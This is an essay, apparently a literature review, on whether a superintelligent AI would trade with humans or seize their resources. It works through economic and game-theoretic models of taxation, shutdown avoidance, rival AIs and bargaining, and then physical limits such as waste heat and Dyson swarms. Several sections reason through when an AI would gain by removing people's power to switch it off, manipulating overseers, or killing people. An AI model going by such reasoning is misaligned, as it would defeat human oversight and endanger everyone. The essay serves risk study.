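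Whether s reaches T depends on whether people or robots need less to keep working. Suppose the deposit yields 60 units of zinc a period whoever works it, and people need to keep 30 of them to live and go on working, so the AI can collect at most 30 in tax. If robots can do the same work using 20 units' worth of energy and spare parts, the AI gets 40 by replacing the people. If robots need 55, it gets only 5 by replacing them, which gives it a strong reason to keep the miners alive.

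Building the robots would also cost something, and this reverses Thompson's point about patience, because the patient AI is now the one that steals. Suppose the robots cost 90 in the first period, so that seizure brings in only 10 at first and 40 in each later period. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would value seizure at 50 and taxing at 60, so it would leave the miners in place. An AI with a factor of 0.99 would value seizure at 3,970 and taxing at 3,000. Seizure is worth more whenever the discount factor is above two-thirds.

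Thompson does give a reason why a superintelligence might not want to work the mine. Its processing power might be better used to design spacecraft or tiny machines, in which case it would be cheaper to leave the digging to people. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it has the same limits. The cost of running mining robots includes whatever else the AI could have done with the chips that control them, but this adds little if each robot needs only a cheap chip. Keeping the miners also has an opportunity cost if they use land or energy that the AI could put to better use.

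### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth and bleakest situation, the AI gets only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same people, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson borrows a solution from economist Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west-central Africa. People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so to get any worthwhile amount it has to pay first and collect later.

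The AI will pay people in advance if it doesn't mind the delay too much. Suppose trading is worth E to the AI, ignoring people is worth I, and β is the value it places on later delivery as a fraction of the value of immediate delivery. It pays in advance when β ≥ I/E. If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8. In the model, people always deliver what they promised, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had.

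But the AI in this model can take only the zinc that people have already produced, not the mine. If it can take the mine and work it with its own robots, it doesn't lose anything it needs when people stop working.

Thompson comes close to this case in the paper's conclusion, which considers an AI that doesn't rely on anything people provide. Thompson writes that such an AI would have little reason to steal but might do great damage through pollution, which people might be able to pay it to stop. However, an AI that doesn't need human workers can still want the land they live on, as the calculating AI with a full set of robots does. People would also have to pay it with something it couldn't just take.

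According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape it, and that the AI is short-sighted. This holds as long as the AI gains most from what people produce. When it gains more from taking the resources they live on, neither the AI's far-sightedness nor having somewhere to flee protects them any longer.

### While the AI still needs people

At first, a seizure would leave any real AI with very little. A blog post by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably doom itself. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The specialised chips that AIs run on last about five to seven years. If each chip lasted six years, their ages were evenly spread, and nobody made any more, half would be gone in three years.

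Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know has never been written down and is taught through something like an apprenticeship, so other organisations have struggled to copy it.

A superintelligence could perhaps work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts replies that it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tried. Robots as dexterous as people wouldn't be enough either, since most people couldn't make a chip. The AI could practise first, but an AI running its own chip factory would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force specialists to work for it until it had learned their skills, but it would need a large number of them in many countries. And if it didn't care whether it survived,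 it presumably had no long-term goals, so it had less reason to seize everything.

A reader who commented on the post agreed that an AI would need a habitable Earth for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The reader argued that the post overstates the obstacles because it doesn't explore how an AI might solve them. For example, an AI could stockpile spare chips, or temporarily use older designs that are easier to make. It also wouldn't have to practise in secret if companies were paying it to automate their mines, power stations and chip factories. Each company would automate to save on wages, and together they could remove the AI's dependence on people without anyone having decided to.

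This objection does little to weaken the argument from resource seizure, which doesn't require everyone to die at once. In the story of the calculating AI, people die after robots have taken over the repairs. But the objection is a reason to doubt that a new superintelligence would wipe everyone out in its first week. As long as the AI depended on people, it would do better to keep them healthy and working, which would give them time to notice what it was doing and try to stop it.

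### An AI that fears its own helpers

The economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason why an AI might stick to trade. It would have to become powerful before it could take anything by force, and it might lose everything in the attempt. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) argues that an AI that wanted only paperclips could face the same control problem with other AIs that people face with it.

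The model is a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would want as much power as possible, and would soon be strong enough to take the paperclip AI's resources, leaving it with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It can safely switch on research AIs, since they don't gather power themselves and would avoid creating a power specialist for the same reason. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and has to get its resources by voluntary trade.

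Gans discusses two ways this could fail. First, the AI might be better than people at writing goals, and could create a specialist whose only aim was to hand over whatever it seized. Gans doubts that this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it was no longer needed and so would keep gathering power, much as Bostrom's AI keeps counting its million paperclips. Second, an AI could improve without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goal. Gans accepts that the danger would then return, and leaves the question to AI researchers. A plain-language version, VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, adds that the greater risk may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

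An AI might also run copies of itself, which would share its goal and have less reason to turn on it. The result also depends on betrayal being certain. An AI with a proportional goal accepts long odds for a large enough gain, so it might take the risk even if there were only a small chance that the specialist would stay loyal. Fear of its helpers would restrain a more cautious AI much more.

Gans's argument is about how an AI would become able to defeat humanity. In the argument from resource seizure, the AI is assumed to have that ability already. If Gans is right, fewer AIs would gain it, but those that did would either have solved the problem of controlling their helpers or never faced it, and they would be free to take what they wanted.

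### Giving AIs the right to make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to make trade worthwhile before any AI becomes that strong. They start from the fact that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI has unwanted goals can delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the company. An AI that understood this would have a reason to attack first, which would give people who understood the AI a reason to attack before it did.

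In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise by people not to switch the AI off wouldn't solve it, because they would do better by breaking the promise and the AI would expect them to break it.

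Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, a single trade yields far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But trades can continue indefinitely, while an attack ends them, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than 5,000.

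This leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount factor from one trade to the next is 0.999, no number of trades would be enough, because even an endless series is worth only 3,000 today. For trade to beat seizure, the factor has to be above 0.9994. Almost any AI that made thousands of trades a day would meet that threshold, but one that traded once a week would need a yearly discount factor of about 0.97.

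Trade would not guarantee peace either, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help both sides expect peace. To support this, they cite research on human societies, including a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today.

Whether an AI would trade with people or take from them depends largely on whether people would have anything left to sell. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI might trade for resources only until it had bought the ones it wanted, and that for trade to continue after that, human work would have to stay valuable. They give the example of an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible, which is similar to the calculating AI. If it is short of chips, it might hire people to look after its servers, because controlling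 repair robots would use chips that it could use to find primes. People don't need those chips to live, so both sides gain. If it is short of energy instead, it would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", because people need energy too and robots would do the repairs with less of it.

Salib and Goldstein think a more capable AI might escape this shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. But it could also make more chips. An AI with a proportional goal would keep adding whichever it was short of, and both chip factories and power stations use land and water. People would stay safe only if the AI remained short of something they don't need, and nothing in the model ensures that.

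The proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability, which might lose a war. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference to an AI that could attack and lose almost nothing, and that had no use for human work. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way". They add that very few AIs would be that strong, since people facing defeat could destroy much of what the AI had hoped to gain.

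Even a side that was almost certain to win a war could gain by avoiding it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. Now suppose the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. The AI could expect about 98% of the original total and people about 1%, so both would still do better with a settlement that left people 1.5%. But neither side could hold the other to the settlement because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, if one side broke an agreement on that scale and won, no courts would remain to enforce it.

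## Why control might have to be exclusive: rivals, interference and conflict

A settlement that left people 1.5% of the world's resources would also let them use that share against the AI. The AI might care more about that risk than about giving up the 1.5%.

### Access and exclusive control

The calculating AI has access to a river if it can pump out cooling water while the towns downstream go on drinking, and exclusive control if it can also shut off the towns' pumps. Even if there is enough water for everyone, access lasts only until somebody else drains the river, dams it or cuts the power to the AI's pumps. Exclusive control lets the AI take the towns' share of the water and secures its own supply for as long as its project lasts.

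Controlling resources doesn't by itself kill anyone, but the AI might have a reason to evict people if they could switch it off, obstruct it, or build a second superintelligence with other goals, or if another AI could take the resources first.

These threats don't all fit the argument from resource seizure equally well. If an AI killed people to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor, their deaths would be a precaution, not a side effect. A race between two AIs could kill people as a side effect, because neither AI would have time to keep its industry from ruining the human habitat.

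### What an off-switch costs an AI

Theorems by Turner and colleagues suggest that patient agents tend to avoid being shut down. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) asks how much an agent loses because people can intervene, and when it would gain by removing their power to do so.

Suppose an agent expects to achieve an amount X of its goal if nobody intervenes. If people intervene with probability v, and intervention reduces that amount by L on average, the agent can expect only X − vL. Clark calls the expected loss vL the discount, d. A higher chance of intervention makes d larger whatever the goal is, provided that the goal takes time, that the agent has to keep running to achieve it, and that the agent sees intervention as pure interference.

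The agent can accept this loss, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they are less inclined to intervene, or remove their power to do so, in the extreme case by killing them. Compared with accepting the loss, removal gains it

q(d − S) − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that removal succeeds, S is what the agent loses when people no longer supply it with anything, c is what the agent gives up to make the attempt, p is the chance that the attempt fails and provokes people to intervene, and d′ is what the agent loses if they do.

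Suppose the calculating AI expects to complete 1,000 runs if left alone, and there is a 10% chance that people will interfere and make it lose 500. Then d, its expected loss from interference, is 50 runs. If it still needs people to make its chips, and would complete 200 fewer runs without them, removing them would leave it 150 runs worse off, even if doing so took no resources and was certain to work. Once robots have replaced people, S is 0. Suppose an attempt then uses resources worth 5 runs, and failure means losing all 1,000. By trying, the AI would lose 55 runs on average if its chance of success were 90%, but gain 35 if it were 99%. As Clark points out, the threat of severe punishment does not deter an agent that is confident of winning.

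Clark's main result is about an AI that wants people to flourish. Killing them would defeat its purpose, but manipulating its overseers might not. Clark estimates that the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators number roughly 20,000, out of 8.1 billion people. An AI that added up everyone's welfare would count harm to the overseers as at most a few millionths of the total. Such an AI could take away people's authority while keeping them alive and well.

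Clark also gave eight AI models only the premises and asked what followed. Six of them concluded in most of their answers that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. This suggests that a capable AI could work out the argument for itself, but it isn't evidence that any of these models would act on it.

The model shows that human intervention reduces what such an agent can expect to achieve, but not that the reduction is large. Hardware failures also reduce what it can expect to achieve, perhaps by more. If people rarely had cause to intervene, the discount d would be close to zero and hardly worth removing. An agent that expected people to catch its mistakes would see intervention as helpful, which could turn the discount into a benefit. Clark's formula also covers only one decision by one agent. It leaves out an AI that spends years making itself self-sufficient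 before it acts, and rival AIs, against which people might be useful allies.

### A second superintelligence

People who couldn't harm a superintelligence themselves might still build something that could. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that if humanity has just built one superintelligence, it could build another, which could be a real threat to the first. The first AI could watch everyone closely enough to stop any such project, despite clever attempts to evade its surveillance, or it could make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever people built. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than either.

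In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that guarding people would take very few resources. An advanced AI could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which could also run the person's housing and local machinery. Shulman estimated that the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else.

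A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the AI's resources. A person's food supplies about 100 watts. Suppose guarding each person takes ten times as much, or 1 kilowatt. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 trillion watts, more than twice the world's present electricity generation, so an AI that ran on today's power stations couldn't do it. An AI that captured all the sunlight reaching the Earth would need about 0.005% of its supply, and one with a Dyson swarm would need about one part in 50 trillion.

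An AI might not have to guard every individual, though. Building a superintelligence takes a great deal of electricity and advanced chips that few companies can make. An AI with exclusive control of the chip factories and large data centres could block a competitor without controlling farmland. Hidden stocks of chips could still threaten its control, as could someone finding a way to build a superintelligence with much less hardware.

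Shulman's reply doesn't fully answer Soares if the AI is completely indifferent to human survival. Soares compares guarding people with killing them. Guarding could take very few resources and still take more than killing, because it continues for as long as people exist, while killing them happens once. Such an AI would choose whichever option used fewer resources, even if the difference were tiny. Shulman's estimate does show that a powerful AI with even a slight reason to keep people alive wouldn't have to abandon them for the sake of security.

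A weaker AI has more reason to kill. Christiano suggested in the same discussion that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, or that it might make threats and carry them out to force people to back down. He thought a very powerful AI would gain only a negligible advantage from killing people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, likewise predicts more deaths if the AI is less powerful, because it would find it harder to be nearly certain of victory while leaving people alive. But a weak AI might also spare people to keep human allies.

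The same AI might be weak at first and powerful later. It could have its strongest reason to kill people while it is still weak, and they might all be dead by the time it could guard them using very few of its resources.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would do nothing while an AI's industry made the Earth unliveable. He thinks they would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. This is plausible if people could still damage the AI's factories. An AI that could guard everybody with negligible effort would have much less reason to kill them for resisting.

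### A race between two AIs

Another AI could be a more serious rival than people, and Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He reasoned that expanding a few days sooner would hardly increase the total resources AIs could eventually use, but could greatly increase one AI's share.

Suppose two equally strong, calculating AIs are competing for 2,048 units of raw material in space. Each starts with 1 unit and doubles its holdings every month until nothing is left to claim. The second AI can keep the Earth liveable by delaying its expansion.

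| Delay | First AI's units | Second AI's units | Months until all is claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10.0 |
| Second AI waits one month | 1,365 | 683 | 10.4 |
| Second AI waits three months | 1,820 | 228 | 10.8 |
| Both wait one month | 1,024 | 1,024 | 11.0 |

If only the second AI waits a month, the two still claim all 2,048 units, less than two weeks later than if it hadn't waited. But the second AI loses a third of what it would have had, and it might lose the rest too if the first AI uses its larger industry to attack. The delay might not save anyone, since the first AI's factories could ruin the planet on their own.

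If both wait, each ends up with as much as before, only a month later. A faint preference for human survival might make both accept that delay, but it wouldn't make one of them give up a third of its resources by waiting alone. Redwood Research therefore lists an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate as one of the conditions under which slight concern for people wouldn't protect them. In Thompson's model, by contrast, rival AIs can help people by giving them somewhere to go.

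The size of the penalty depends on how fast the AIs grow. If their holdings doubled once a year, waiting a month would only reduce the second AI's share from 50% to about 48.6%. A race also requires closely matched rivals. Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If so, the leading AI could wait without losing out to a rival, but an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to wait.

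### Bargaining instead of fighting

Both AIs in the race would gain from an agreement to slow down. They would also gain from avoiding a war, for the same reason as the two sides in Salib and Goldstein's example. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two parties dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole sum but pays $20, so fighting is worth only $30 to each. More generally, suppose the first side would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂ as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides do better than in a war if the first side gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

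This holds if neither side likes gambling for its own sake and if they can divide what they are fighting over. Two AIs with proportional goals would meet the first condition, and raw materials can be divided. Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational parties might still fight.

One reason rivals may fight rather than reach a deal is that they disagree about who would win and can't settle the question by talking. If each side is sure it would win, and so values war at $80, no division of $100 will satisfy both. Either side could reveal its true strength, but the other has little reason to believe a rival that stands to gain by exaggerating. Revealing a real advantage can also destroy it. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew far more about both armies than Russia did, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

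The other explanation is that one side might later break the agreement. A large advantage from striking first can lead to this. If whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each side. Together they would need $110 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide.

A shift in power can also make promises worthless. Suppose two AIs are competing for one unit of energy per period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so that a unit in every period, starting now, is worth 10 today. A war would lose each side the equivalent of 1 unit. The leading AI has a 70% chance of winning a war now, but from the next period on, its rival would have an 80% chance. War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the leader. If the leader waits, the most it can get is the whole unit now and then 0.1 per period, since the rival, once stronger, will offer only enough to make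 war not worth fighting. That is worth 1.9 today, so the leader attacks.

Both would do better if the rival gave the leader 0.65 units in every period. The leader would get a total of 6.5, and the rival would get 3.5 instead of the 2 it could expect from a war now. The rival could promise to do this, but once it was stronger, it would gain by breaking the promise. In Fearon's account, a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. An AI worried about a second superintelligence is in a similar position, because people could promise never to build one but couldn't guarantee that everyone would keep the promise for ever.

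In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between people and AIs of broadly human ability, because the AIs' capabilities are hard to measure, nobody fully understands how the systems work, and their power might increase in sudden jumps.

AIs might bargain with each other more successfully. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on whether AI could end struggles between great powers, they could inspect each other's weights, the numbers that determine how a system behaves, or jointly train a new AI to hold the weapons and enforce their agreement. Even AIs with completely incompatible goals would prefer a lottery, weighted by their relative strength, to a war that destroyed part of what they were fighting over. The essay acknowledges that inspecting weights does not by itself reveal how a system will behave, and that one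 party might sabotage the jointly trained AI. But the parties would need only enough confidence in the deal to prefer it to a war. Gaining that confidence could take time, and one AI might win outright first.

An agreement between AIs would also serve whoever held power when the AIs made it. Two AIs that gave human survival no weight could divide the Earth peacefully and still make it unliveable, since neither would ask the other to slow down. People would benefit only if at least one of the AIs had a reason to include human survival in the agreement.

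## How industrial growth on Earth could make it unliveable

A single AI that held all of the Earth would keep building, and so would two AIs that had divided it between them. According to premise 4, this would make the planet unliveable for people. We can largely work out how much building that would take from a few figures for mass and energy.

### Bodies, forests and sunlight

Human bodies are a poor source of material. Humanity's 400 million tonnes make up about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast microscopic self-copying machines could consume all life on Earth, and puts carbon at about 23% of the human body by weight. Humanity therefore contains about 90 million tonnes of carbon. The same paper estimates that the world's coal contains at least 10 trillion tonnes of carbon.

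Human bodies would also be a poor source of fuel. At Freitas's figure of 10⁷ joules per kilogram of living matter, all of humanity would yield about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about half a minute.

Forests and grasslands hold more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that the living matter on a square metre of land contains about 10⁸ joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. Soares gave the same ratio in *But why would the AI kill us?*, but said he was quoting from memory and hadn't done the calculation for years. Freitas's figures support it, although they count only eight hours of visible sunlight a day. The Earth absorbs an average of 2 × 10⁷ joules per square metre per day across all wavelengths, which would reduce the estimate to five days' worth.

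The planetary total is less certain. Freitas estimates that the biosphere contains about 10²³ joules, the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in ten days. Multiplying 10⁸ joules per square metre by the Earth's land area gives only 1.5 × 10²² joules, or a day and a half of sunlight. Freitas's figure is larger because he assumes a greater mass of living things and treats it all as wood. By either estimate, the Earth absorbs more energy from sunlight in a month than all its living things contain.

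### How much heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero at −273°C. If industry releases extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that heat as well.

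The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the figures needed to compare human energy use with the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth has a surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres and intercepts sunlight over a disc with a quarter of that area, for a total of 1.73 × 10¹⁷ watts. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives almost the same total, 1.75 × 10¹⁷. The planet reflects about 30% and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about one six-thousandth of the sunlight absorbed.

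With no extra heat, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 K. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer than that, because greenhouse gases trap heat near it. If industry adds Q watts that the Sun would not have delivered anyway, the radiating temperature becomes

T = 255 K × (1 + Q/(1.2 × 10¹⁷))^(1/4)

Suppose Q is 10% of the absorbed sunlight, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. The fourth root of 1.1 is 1.024, so the temperature rises by about 6 K. This is 600 times the heat humanity produces today, so energy use would have to double a little over nine times to reach it, since nine doublings multiply energy use by 512. The table shows how long it would take to reach various amounts of heat, starting from today's energy use.

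| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings needed | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 K | 5.9 | 411 | 139 | 6 |
| 5% | 3.1 K | 8.2 | 573 | 193 | 8 |
| 10% | 6.1 K | 9.2 | 643 | 216 | 9 |
| 20% | 11.9 K | 10.2 | 713 | 240 | 10 |

These temperature estimates are probably too low, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect this to warm the surface by around 3 degrees once such feedbacks have taken effect. Extra heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight is 24 watts per square metre, six times as much, so the eventual warming could be nearer 18 degrees than 6.

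However, the planet would take time to warm. Freitas (2000) estimates that warming all the oceans by one degree takes about 6 × 10²⁴ joules. At 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, that would take about 16 years even if none of the heat escaped. The air needs only a thousandth as much heat, so places far from the sea would warm long before the deep ocean did. If energy use doubled every year, the planet's actual temperature would lag behind the figures in the table, which show where it was heading.

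With yearly doubling, rising temperatures would also give people little warning. After six years, industrial heat would have committed the planet to about 0.6 K of warming, less than greenhouse gases have already caused. Three or four years later, it would have committed the planet to a climate unlike any humans have lived in.

### A thousand years at one per cent

Balbi and Lingam are interested in alien civilisations and don't discuss AI in the paper. They use simple models of an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants increase their energy use by a fixed percentage every year, and estimate when the resulting heat would damage the biosphere and finally deprive the planet of liquid water. They find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth.

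The result depends on growth continuing at the same rate for centuries, and there is no reason to expect that of human societies. Balbi and Lingam say a civilisation could avoid making its planet unliveable by ending its growth, moving its industry into space or shading the planet from its star. Humans who noticed their planet warming would have good reason to do one of these things, but an indifferent AI would do so only if it served the AI's own goal.

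Heat would eventually be a problem for the calculating AI too, since its chips need cooling. But chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person. In theory, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature. Warming the planet's surface from today's average of 288 K to 330 K (57°C) would therefore raise that minimum by only about 15%. The cooling system would also have to work harder. The AI might accept both drawbacks if a hotter planet let it run many more chips.

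Shading the planet to offset industrial heat could also harm people, by reducing the light available to crops. If industry produced heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, blocking a tenth of the sunlight would offset it, and crops might still grow. If industrial heat grew to equal all the absorbed sunlight, keeping the Earth cool would require blocking all sunlight.

### The runaway greenhouse

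The formula stops working when the air becomes moist enough. Infrared from the ground can't pass straight through a thick layer of water vapour, so what reaches space comes from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature hardly changes as the ground heats up. In climate models, an atmosphere like this can radiate at most about 280 to 300 watts per square metre, compared with the roughly 240 that Earth radiates now. Extra heat of 40 to 60 watts per square metre, or roughly 17% to 25% of the absorbed sunlight, would therefore push the planet past the limit. In what climate scientists call a runaway greenhouse, it would take in more heat than it could radiate and keep warming until the oceans had evaporated.

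Energy use would reach that limit after ten to eleven doublings, only about one more than it takes to produce the 6 K of warming.

A planet can also lose its water without passing the limit. Balbi and Lingam say this "moist greenhouse" starts at a surface temperature of about 330 K. Water vapour then rises into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen escapes into space. The oceans would take a very long time to disappear this way, but the heat would kill people first, because sweating no longer cools the body when the air is humid and hotter than about 35°C.

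Boiling the oceans would be one of the slowest ways for an AI to kill people, because it takes so much energy. The oceans contain about 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, most of it at around 4°C. Heating it to 100°C would take about 5.5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it to steam would take another 3 × 10²⁷. If industry released heat equal to 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs and none of that heat escaped, boiling the oceans would take about 9,500 years, and crops would fail thousands of years before that.

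### Farmland, mines and air

The waste-heat calculation applies to energy that the Sun would not have delivered to the Earth anyway, such as energy from nuclear reactors, fossil fuels or collectors in space that beam power down. An AI that used solar panels on the ground would mostly redirect heat that was already coming, but it would need land for the panels.

Averaged over day and night, land receives roughly 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, and a panel that is 20% efficient turns this into 36 watts of electricity. Covering all the world's farmland, about 5 × 10¹³ square metres, with panels would supply about 90 times as much power as humanity uses now, which is enough for six or seven doublings of power use. Covering all land on Earth would supply about 270 times as much, enough for eight doublings. An AI that relied on solar power would therefore run out of land before its waste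 heat became the main danger, and people would starve before they overheated. It would probably start with deserts, where the sunlight is strong and nobody farms, but its power use would outgrow them only one or two doublings before it outgrew all the land on Earth.

Panels also warm the planet somewhat, because they are dark. The ground and sea reflect about 23 watts per square metre of sunlight back into space. If the whole surface were black, the Earth would absorb about 10% more sunlight and warm by another 6 K, before counting climate feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam therefore find that a growing civilisation can't avoid the problem by switching from nuclear or fossil energy to its star's light.

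The Earth scientist Kleidon describes a more general conflict in which the living world's productivity is naturally limited, so the more of its energy people take, the less remains for everything else. Kleidon is writing about farming's effect on wild species, but if an AI took energy in the same way, people would be among the species left with less. All the plants on Earth capture about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, according to Freitas (2000), so three doublings of today's energy use would give industry more power than the whole living world runs on.

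Mining would take land too. Humanity now extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, according to the UN Environment Programme. If extraction grew in line with energy use, it would reach 60 trillion tonnes a year by the time waste heat equalled 10% of absorbed sunlight. That would be enough to cover all the land on Earth with about 15 centimetres of rock every year. Mines are concentrated in a few places, so most land would not be dug up, but the waste rock and poisoned water would have to be put somewhere. A more efficient AI might need less material for each unit of energy, and it could recycle its old machines.

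An AI might also change the air on purpose, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal and the calculating AI doesn't need to breathe. Removing the oxygen would be a huge project, though, so the AI would more likely protect its metal with gold plating and paint. Freitas (2000) puts the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.5% of it. To halve the oxygen in ten years, the AI would have to bind some 5.5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms a year, about 550 times the mass of everything humanity now extracts annually.

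Chip factories already use small quantities of nitrogen trifluoride and sulphur hexafluoride, greenhouse gases that trap thousands of times more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Companies try to capture or destroy these gases. An AI that built hundreds of times as many factories would have no reason to do this unless it wanted to keep the planet cool.

### A swarm around the Sun

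Soares wrote that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere. That is true only if the AI sends the waste heat somewhere else.

If a swarm of solar collectors inside the Earth's orbit blocked all sunlight and sent its waste heat away from the Earth, the planet would have only its internal heat, about 0.05 watts per square metre. It would cool towards 31 K (−242°C), cold enough to freeze the air solid. At first, the Earth would lose heat as fast as it now absorbs it from sunlight. That would cool the whole atmosphere by about 2 degrees a day if the ground and sea gave up no heat. The land would begin to freeze within weeks, but the deep ocean would stay liquid under its ice for a very long time.

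However, the calculating AI would turn all the electricity from its swarm back into heat. If the swarm radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much energy as before, but as infrared. Its average temperature could settle at about 5°C. Nothing would grow in the dark, so people without artificial light for their crops would still starve.

A swarm further out would make the Earth too hot. Its collectors would absorb sunlight and radiate some of the heat back towards the planets they enclose. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?* reports a calculation by the physicist Ian Marius Peters that a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K, enough to vaporise the oceans. His paper *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025) finds that life on Earth could persist only if the swarm extended beyond the Earth's orbit. Solar panels also have to stay cool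 to work well, as Universe Today explains, which is another reason to place them far from the Sun.

Peters also designed a partial swarm that would leave the Earth habitable. It would orbit at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Rock like that in the Earth's crust is about 28% silicon, so an AI would have to process more rock than the planet Mercury contains. Thinner collectors would need less silicon, but an AI building this design would have to take apart several moons or a planet, possibly the Earth.

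In the discussion beneath Soares's essay, Christiano argued that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Estimates of the growth involved support his argument. Peters's partial swarm would supply nearly 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses now, so power use would have to double almost 40 times to reach that level. If the early growth happened on Earth, the planet would become unliveable after about ten doublings, long before a swarm dimmed the Sun.

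### How fast machines can build machines

Ten doublings could take ten years or 700, depending on how quickly an AI's industry can copy itself. Humanity used about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts in 1998, according to Freitas (1999). Comparing this with the 2022 figure suggests growth of roughly 2% a year, although the two estimates may count energy slightly differently. No whole economy in history has come close to doubling its energy use every year.

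Physics doesn't rule out very fast industrial growth. A present-day solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy that went into making it, so if all the energy from panels went into making more of them, their number could double in about a year. In practice, some of that energy would have to go into mines, roads and factories, and into the calculations the AI wanted it for. Each new factory also takes time to build, and a shortage of any one part could delay the rest. An AI with better panels and tireless robots might still manage a doubling every year or two, though this is a guess, since nobody has done the engineering.

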